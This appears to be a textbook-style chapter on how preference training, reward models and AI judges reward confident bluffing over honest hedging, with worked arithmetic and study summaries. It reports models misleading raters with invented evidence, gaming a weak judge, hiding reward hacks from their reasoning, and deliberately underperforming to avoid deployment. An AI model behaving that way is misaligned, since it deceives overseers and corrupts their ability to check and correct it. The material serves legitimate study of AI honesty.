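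*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this method usually treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference. But raters' judgements vary with their instructions, expertise and fatigue, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A reward model can predict these raters' choices perfectly and still be unable to distinguish true claims from false ones, because its loss measures how well it predicts which of two texts a rater chose.

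A chatbot's report is everything in its response that conveys confidence. The reward model scores that report by predicting how much a rater will like it, so the truth of the answer affects the score only to the extent that raters notice whether it is true.

### When bluffing wins the comparison

Suppose a model is 50% sure of an answer and can state it flatly or with a hedge. Raters choose the flat version 70% of the time unless they spot an error in it, in which case it always loses. If they catch a fraction c of errors, the flat version wins

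0.7 × (1 − 0.5c)

of its comparisons. This is more than half as long as c is below 4/7, so bluffing pays unless raters catch more than about 57% of errors. If the reward model can't tell right answers of this kind from wrong ones, it learns this average, and the flat version gets the higher score whenever it wins more than half the time.

The required catch rate depends on how sure the model is. If p is the model's belief and h is the flat version's share of wins when raters spot no error, bluffing pays when

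c < (1 − 1/(2h)) / (1 − p).

The table uses h = 70%.

| Belief that the answer is right | Flat answer pays unless raters catch more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% of errors |
| 30% | 41% of errors |
| 50% | 57% of errors |
| 70% | 95% of errors |
| 80% | it always pays |

If raters catch fewer than 29% of errors, the unhedged answer scores higher than the hedged one even when the model assigns zero probability to the answer being correct. Raters would have to check facts to prevent this, but they often work quickly on subjects they don't know well.

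### How raters and reward models treat hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence about real preferences in *Relying on the Unreliable*, which examined four datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They were biased against doubt but did not favour emphasis, since phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

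This bias is much milder than the one in the worked example. If the 9% gap means that plain texts won 54.5% of the comparisons, a model that is 50% sure would gain by bluffing only if raters caught fewer than about 17% of errors. But the results already reflect any errors the annotators noticed, so the annotators' dislike of hedging itself could be stronger or weaker than the gap suggests.

The reward model showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. These fragments contained no answer, so they were unlike the reward model's training texts, and the scores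 may exaggerate its bias in ordinary use.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from successive stages of training. Base versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, as did a GPT-3 model trained only on examples. The versions trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on copies of the same response that differed only in stated confidence. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and added a line giving a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the prompt didn't explain what the number meant.

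More recent reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". It measured how often each model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points across models. The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested dropped the least, but its accuracy was often close to chance anyway.

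Skywork-Llama-8B, then at the top of a leading reward-model ranking, lost 27.1 points. On school mathematics, it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73% of the time, and when both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases. A chatbot trained on these scores would earn more reward for a wrong answer by leaving out the hedge.

### Training against fallible raters

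The worked example treats the catch rate as fixed, but a chatbot can lower it by making its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They had Llama 2 7B answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot responses. Raters then had three minutes to decide which option was right.

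Training raised the share of responses that raters approved by 6 percentage points with the specialised reward model and 9 with the general one, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35% with the specialised reward model and from 53% to 30% with the general one. The models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments.

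In the worked example, the first of these changes would make bluffing win more than half the time. A flat answer from a model that is 50% sure wins 49% of comparisons with a hedged answer when raters catch 59% of errors, and 58% when they catch 35%. This illustrates the incentive but doesn't measure it, because Wen and colleagues' raters judged single responses rather than comparing flat answers with hedged ones.

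The same thing happened with programming. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Approval rose by 14 points, again with little change in correctness, and raters' verdicts were wrong 46% of the time, up from 31%. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

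Wen and colleagues also found that raters became more confident in their mistaken approvals, but their payment scheme makes this hard to interpret. If a rater claimed 100% confidence in a verdict on a program, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. If they claimed 75%, they earned $4 or $2. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues chose the payments to discourage "unsure" answers. They acknowledge that the scheme wasn't a proper scoring rule, and they warn against reading the stated confidences as probabilities.

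Chatbots still rarely hedge when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested five recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out what it was about, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

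Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so the hedges that did appear carried some information. But wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 (0.5 is chance). The scoring used a strict definition of a hedge, which included "I think" and "might" but not "likely". The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats.

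Sadi and colleagues measured behaviour but did not test what caused it. Human preferences are one plausible explanation, but rewards based only on whether an answer is right or wrong also give a model no incentive to hedge, and developers commonly use both in training.

### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs that don't need an answer key. Both use PPO, which the previous section compared with GRPO.

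The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Its extra training data contain each response twice, once with a random high confidence and once with a random low one. The loss trains the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher if raters chose the response and lower if they rejected it.

This loss is also a log score. If raters choose a given kind of response with probability π, the loss is lowest when the high-confidence copy's reward exceeds the low-confidence copy's by ln(π/(1 − π)), which is positive when π is above one half and negative when it is below. The training data never pair a confidence score of 7 with a 10 and contain no scores from 4 to 6, so the reward model learns whether high confidence suits a response but not how high it should be. It also learns from the raters' choice, not from whether the response is correct, so a correct response that lost to a better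 one trains it to favor low confidence.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. The developers remove the confidence line from the response, obtain the score r̂ for what is left, and compare it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If the model stated a confidence s between 0 and 1, its reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − ½).

Suppose right answers score 1 above the running average and wrong ones 1 below it. The adjustment is then 2s − 1 for a right answer and 1 − 2s for a wrong one, which is the improper linear rule from the first section, doubled and shifted by a constant. With a belief of 70%, the expected adjustment is 0.8s − 0.4, which comes to 0.16 for honestly stating 70% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

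In the general case too, the expected adjustment is linear in s, so the best report is 100% if the model's expected score for its answer is above the average and 0% if it is below, never an intermediate value such as 70%. An answer can also score above the average for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as a pleasant style or a prompt that tends to get high scores.

The 2 in the formula is the largest safe weight. At 2, a model that states 0% confidence receives r̄ whatever its answer, so it gains nothing by improving a poor answer. With any larger weight, such a model would earn more for a worse answer, and the deliberate errors that appeared with the Brier score alone could return. Leng and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. Larger weights generally improved calibration but slightly lowered the model's scores on a test of conversation.

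### Why measured calibration improved anyway

The table shows Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first reasoning. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
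| PPO, no requests for confidence | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 47% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO, some requests for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The third row is the clearest test of the uncorrected reward. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the ordinary reward model scored the whole response, including that number. The model learned to claim complete certainty. A model that always claims 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, and this model's ECE was close to its error rate on both tests in the table. On school mathematics, its accuracy was 10.5% and its ECE was 0.895, the same as its error rate.

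In the second row, where the models weren't asked for a confidence during training, Llama's ECE fell on four of the six tests, partly because its accuracy rose. Mistral 7B's ECE rose on most of them. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but the harm is much more consistent when the reward model scores answers that include a stated confidence.

PPO-C lowered ECE on all six tests compared with ordinary PPO, even though confidence reports of 0% and 100% maximize its reward. This was possible because the model didn't reach those extremes. The running average follows the scores, so some answers land above it and others below. If a model can't predict which side an answer will fall on, the expected adjustment is zero for every report, and the reward doesn't push it toward either extreme. Training was also short, at about 20,000 prompts, most of which didn't ask for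 a confidence level.

Leng and colleagues tested a variant without this balance, in which the average stayed fixed at its starting value while the model trained. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was then 11.7% and its ECE 0.883, which again add up to 1, and its AUROC was 0.50. Training had probably raised most scores above the old average, so stating higher confidence earned more reward on nearly every answer. The linear rule then pushed stated confidence to the maximum, as the arithmetic predicts.

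A lower ECE also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 by moving the model's confidence closer to its average accuracy, but the model's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.58. On TruthfulQA, the model's AUROC fell slightly below chance.

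PPO-M is an even clearer example. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Mistral 7B got 88.8% right, with an excellent ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.51. Saying "9 out of 10" every time would have produced an ECE of 0.012. The same habit did terribly on a harder test, school mathematics without reasoning, where the model got 10% right and had an ECE of 0.80, which is also what a constant 9 would produce.

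Rewards that check answers against the truth don't fully prevent a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

Leng and colleagues improved discrimination by adding the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For Mistral 7B, this raised AUROC on SciQ from 0.58 to 0.72 and cut ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10. Preference data can therefore help teach a model which answers deserve confidence, at least where raters tend to prefer correct answers.

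Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation. They averaged its activations separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the averages as a "hedging direction", and removed that direction before the model computed its score. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The edited models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly, but mostly scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

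The results were more mixed when Fein and colleagues applied the method to explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest for an answer and whether the reward model judged the question correctly. Fully removing the bias raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it also removed useful information. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged at 0.35.

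Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the corrected hedging scores. Even if the correction carries over to chatbot training, a reward that is neutral about hedging still allows the chatbot to bluff, as right-or-wrong grading does. Where the corrected reward model does encourage hedging, it does so based on its own knowledge, while an honest report would reflect the chatbot's knowledge.

### Stated confidence can survive preference training

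Some early evidence conflicts with this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, measured the confidence of that year's chatbots in two ways, by how often a model gave its most common answer across ten samples and by the probability it stated when asked. The stated probabilities were often better calibrated, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models' token probabilities were far better calibrated than their stated percentages.

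For the model behind ChatGPT at the time, expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.14 when confidence was estimated from sampled answers and 0.07 when the model stated its confidence. On SciQ, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.07 when the model listed four guesses with a probability for each. GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.08 to 0.02. Results were less consistent for Llama 2 70B Chat, whose ECE on TriviaQA halved but whose stated confidence was less useful for choosing which answers to keep.

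This comparison doesn't show that preference training improves stated confidence, because it compares stated confidence only with the same trained model's answer probabilities, which training had damaged. Tian and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the most preferred answers, whereas calibration requires each answer's probability to match how often it is right. Stated confidence could be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.39 for a single stated confidence.

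Rewarding answers for sounding sure often didn't ruin the confidence numbers that models stated, and experiments by Leng and colleagues suggest why. Preference datasets seldom contain requests for a numerical confidence, so raters and reward models rarely reward an inflated one. When Leng and colleagues added such requests to training with an uncorrected reward model, the numbers rose to the top of the scale. If this explanation is right, stated confidence stayed informative in the 2023 chatbots because training had mostly left it out, and it would become less reliable if developers started collecting ordinary preference labels on answers that include it.

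### When a hedge deserves to lose

Raters can have good reasons for disliking hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who can't check the facts should therefore usually choose an emphatic answer over a hedged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people may want caution where safety is at stake but find it annoying in casual conversation.

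Badly placed hedges may also lead people to discard good answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task that people carried out with an AI partner. When the researchers placed hedges only on the partner's errors, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the researchers placed hedges according to the partner's own uncertainty, only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct turns that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though the differences in this second condition were not statistically significant overall.

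In the worked example, raters' dislike of hedges can be useful. If raters caught every error, a flat answer would win more than half its comparisons only when the model's belief exceeded 1/(2h). With h = 70%, the model should answer flatly when it is more than 71% sure and hedge otherwise, which is a sensible policy. If the same raters had no dislike of hedges, h would be 50%, and the model would gain by hedging whenever it was less than certain. Designers sometimes penalise hedges directly to prevent this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward when a caption contains more than a set number of words like "possibly", to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything.

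Real raters miss many errors, so their dislike of hedging encourages bluffing, which may do more lasting damage than over-hedging. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up. People relied on answers with no stated confidence about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so leaving out a hedge had the same effect as claiming to be sure. In one version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and expressed its confidence accurately afterwards. Players made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. In another version, the five early answers were correct but needlessly hedged, and players recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players.

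The raters' reasoning also stops working once their choices are used as a reward. A rater treats a hedge as evidence that an answer is wrong, which is reasonable when the hedge reflects the chatbot's doubt. But the chatbot can get a higher score by giving the same wrong answer without the hedge, and the next rater then has less evidence that the answer is wrong.

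## Feedback from AI judges and written principles

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now use other language models for much of the rating. The developers write down what makes one answer better than another, and a model applies those principles to each pair of responses. Unlike human raters, the model doesn't get tired or bored, but it may be no better than they are at telling whether an answer is true.

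### From written principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful replies without collecting human labels for harm. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles.

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model answered each prompt, then revised its answer in four rounds. In each round, it criticised the answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

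The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses, A and B, to each prompt. The researchers gave both to a separate *feedback model*, which chose one according to a principle, such as preferring the less harmful response. They used the probabilities it assigned to A and B as the label, so a label could be 70% for A instead of a flat choice. They trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

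The feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated on a set of test comparisons, and using them as labels worked much better than using zeros and ones. Calibration suffered when Bai and colleagues asked the feedback model to reason before choosing. Its reasoning usually named a winner, so it then gave that response a probability close to 100%. The researchers therefore *clamped* the labels, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

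Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, a label of 99% trains the reward model to score the winner ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, above the loser, while a label clamped to 60% reduces that lead to about 0.4.

Clamping doesn't restore calibration, because a choice made at 61% and one made at 99% get the same label. Averaging over many similar pairs recovers some of the lost information. If the feedback model picks one kind of response 80% of the time, the average clamped label is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which produces a lead of 0.24. If it picks that kind 60% of the time, the lead is 0.08. The stronger preference still produces the larger lead, although both are small.

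These labels measure the feedback model's uncertainty about which response is less harmful, not the assistant's uncertainty about its own factual claims. The 2022 principles mostly concerned harm.

Later documents address uncertainty directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

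That order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Both sets of payments below follow it.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Confident and wrong | −1.5 | −1 |

With the first set of reward values, a model does best to decline below 30% confidence, hedge between 30% and 80%, and answer without hedging above that. With the second, it should decline below 50% and answer above that, and hedging is never the best choice. A judge that applies the ranking has to choose the reward values itself and know whether the answer is right.

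### What a judge can't see in one answer

Calibration is a property of many claims and their outcomes. Suppose two models both reply "1869, 70% sure", but the first is right 70% of the time when it claims that confidence and the second only 40%. A judge that sees only the words has to give both replies the same score. It can therefore reward an answer for looking calibrated, but can't check that the model is calibrated.

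A judge usually has some opinion about whether the answer is right, but scoring the model against that opinion can reward dishonesty. Suppose the judge scores the model's stated confidence with the Brier score, averaged over the judge's own uncertainty about the answer. The penalty is then lowest when the model states the judge's probability instead of its own. If the model is 70% sure and the judge is 50% sure, the penalty is 0.29 for honestly stating 70% and 0.25 for falsely stating 50%. Although the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, honesty minimizes the penalty here only when the two probabilities match, and they will often differ when the model knows more than the judge.

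Giving the judge an answer key removes this problem and effectively makes the judge a verifier, but developers use AI judges mainly for tasks that have no answer key.

Without an answer key, an AI judge that penalizes hedges and misses errors rewards bluffing, just as human raters do. Suppose it deducts one point for each unhedged error it detects and 0.1 for any hedge. If it detects 30% of errors, hedging raises the model's expected score only when the model is less than 67% sure. If it detects 10% or fewer, hedging never raises it. A written principle that favors humility can turn the deduction for hedging into a bonus, and the model then learns to hedge even when it is certain.

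Bai and colleagues saw something like the second kind of gaming when they trained their assistant for too long. It responded too harshly to harmful prompts and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. A model trained for too long on a principle about intellectual humility might add "I could be wrong" just as automatically.

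### How AI judges treat hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the first kind with a benchmark called EMBER. Its main part contains 2,000 trivia answers written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, which human annotators had marked right or wrong. The researchers added phrases of doubt or certainty to copies of the answers without changing the facts. They asked language models to mark each copy against a reference answer, so the judges did not have to guess which answers were correct.

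The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that two of the judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge accepted wrong answers stated plainly more often than right answers that were hedged. If its verdict were the reward, a model that was 50% confident in its answer would receive 0.74 on average for stating it plainly and 0.30 for hedging. The larger judge had a much milder bias, but the plain answer would still average more, at 0.63 versus 0.58. Under either judge, bluffing would get more reward than hedging at every level of confidence, even if the model were sure its answer was wrong.

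Phrases of certainty also made the judges less likely to accept right answers. The 8B judge accepted 90.1% of right answers that included them, and the 70B judge accepted 94.4%. So these judges seem to favour plain statements over any comment on confidence, as the OpenAssistant reward model did.

The wording of the hedges may explain part of the smaller judge's bias. One hedge was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict marker could read as declining to answer. The last two columns are less certain than the first two because only 156 of the GPT-4 answers were wrong. The five judges, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now. Larger judges were less sensitive to these phrases, so a 2026 judge may do better, but Fein and colleagues' 2026 test of reward models still found a large penalty for hedging.

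Human judges in the same study marked answers by their correctness and showed no bias against hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators chose hedged texts less often, but the OpenAssistant annotators were choosing the reply they preferred, while EMBER asked whether an answer was correct. Asking this narrower question may therefore prevent this bias in human raters, though it didn't in the AI judges.

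The bias also affects comparisons between models. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's outputs, more than 30% of the AI judges' preferences switched to a weaker model. A developer who relied on such judges to choose between two models could easily discard the one that expresses more uncertainty.

### A model that judges its own arguments

Some training methods use no separate judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, judge its own moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that, in each one, no course of action could satisfy both duties. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and arguments that won more comparisons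 earned more reward.

The model's judgments were reasonable by human standards. On a separate set of 15,000 pairs of arguments, it chose the same argument regardless of presentation order about two-thirds of the time, and in 78.5% of those cases it agreed with human raters. But the reward measured only the quality of the argument. A moral dilemma has no recorded outcome that could show whether the verdict was right.

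| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at judging. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Its accuracy on fables, the only measure with a correct answer, fell by about three points. Scoring by a larger model that took no part in training confirmed the changes in indirectness and framing, but showed indirectness falling by only 10.6 points.

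The model's language changed in the same direction. "Must" and "should" became much more common, and the reward favoured these words more than any other feature the researchers tracked. Some of this may come from length, because the reward also penalised longer answers, and a length penalty can by itself lead a model to drop caveats. After the researchers adjusted for length, the rise in these words was about a quarter as large.

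None of this proves that the model started bluffing. It also used "might" and "may" more often, and it described hard cases as ambiguous slightly more often. Indirect advice can be evasive, in which case losing it is an improvement. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because it means the firmer tone didn't come from better judgement.

The gain in consistency isn't evidence of honesty either, because a model that always gives the same wrong verdict is perfectly consistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made the model even more consistent without training by putting four worked examples in the prompt. That cut order effects to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

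### When admitting a fault pays

A judge may do better when it assesses what a model says about its own conduct, since the evidence is often in the transcript. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its answer, called a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the answer.

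Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the incentive with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance, so the model gets more reward on average by cheating. When it then writes its confession, suppose the judge would accept a false denial half the time. The model gets more reward on average by admitting that it cheated if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. It should be easy to convince the judge of a true admission, because the model can point to the line of code that does the cheating.

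The two rewards must be separate. Suppose the trick has worked and earned one point, and the judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. With separate rewards, admitting earns 0.9 on average and denying earns 0.5. If admitting forfeited the point for the answer, it would still earn 0.9, but denying would earn 1.5, including that point.

A model may also be unsure whether it broke a rule. Let m be the probability it assigns to having broken it. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and true denials, 50% of false denials and 30% of false admissions. The average reward is then 0.3 + 0.6m for admitting and 0.9 − 0.4m for denying, so admitting is better when m is above 60%. With a perfect judge the threshold would be 50%. Like right-or-wrong grading, this favours whichever unhedged claim is more likely to be accepted. The model can state its uncertainty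 in the confession, but rewarding it for doing so could also encourage it to list doubts it doesn't have.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, then in a test where the model misbehaved 20% of the time, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI found that most of the missed faults came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A model that doesn't suspect a fault can honestly deny it.

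The most informative experiment used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The judge might also have accepted a false denial, but it could easily check an admission that pointed to the faulty sentence.

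Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, so there was no sign of a general habit of false confession. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to fail on purpose because a high score would supposedly stop its deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid a high score.

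That omission suggests that a judge can't easily check a motive, though it can count words or read code. It would have the same trouble checking a confession such as "I said 90%, but I was only 60% sure". The transcript may contain nothing that proves or disproves it, so a false confession might be as easy to write and as likely to pass as a true one. The confession experiments were also small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

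### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Confession training does not penalize a model for admissions, but a training run at Google accidentally did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended, came to apply to the reasoning a model writes before answering.

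This kind of penalty applies only to shortcuts mentioned in the notes. In Barak and colleagues' example, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average and a trick earns 0.5. If the notes mention the trick, the penalty t reduces its reward to 0.5 − t. If they don't, the trick still earns 0.5, so the model earns the most by cheating without mentioning it, however large the penalty is.

The figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

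If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but wrote less about them. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought cheating was disappearing.

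In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only one comparison run. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Keeping a penalty away from the notes may not be enough if training on the final answer also changes them. As a further precaution in their moral arguments study, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues excluded the reasoning from the direct training update. When they included it, the model sided with the storyteller more often.

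### Scoring reports without knowing the outcome

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth and no judge is good enough to replace that check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for cases such as product reviews. It scores each reporter on how well their report predicts what another reporter says about the same thing.

Suppose two models check a claim that has an even chance of being true. Each reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first model concludes "true", the chance that the second does too is

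0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the first model concludes "false", the chance that the second model says "true" is 0.32. The developers therefore turn the first model's report into a forecast that the second will say "true", 68% if the report is "true" and 32% if it is "false", and apply the Brier score. When the first model has concluded "true", the average penalty is 0.22 for reporting that honestly and 0.35 for reporting "false". The method therefore rewards honesty even though nobody learns whether the claim was true.

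This works only under strong assumptions. The developers have to know how often the two models should agree, and the second model has to be honest. If both models always say "true", whatever the question, each gets a forecast of 68% for something certain to happen, and its penalty is only 0.10, which is lower than if they answered honestly.

A later variant removes this reward by scoring models on their rate of agreement on the same claim minus their rate of agreement on different claims. In the example, two honest models agree 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.18. Two models that always say "true" agree every time in both cases, so they score zero.

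Language models are less likely to make independent errors, because they learn from much of the same text and share many misconceptions. They may also respond to style in the same way. Suppose half of all claims are worded confidently and half hesitantly, regardless of whether they are true, and both models can tell the two tones apart perfectly. If both label every confident claim true and every hesitant one false, they agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different ones. They score 0.5, nearly three times what they would score if they labeled each claim by their best estimate of whether it was true.

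## Debate

A judge who sees only one answer may miss its errors, and training then favours errors that are hard to spot. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for pointing out those errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training repeats it many times, often with a model playing against a copy of itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

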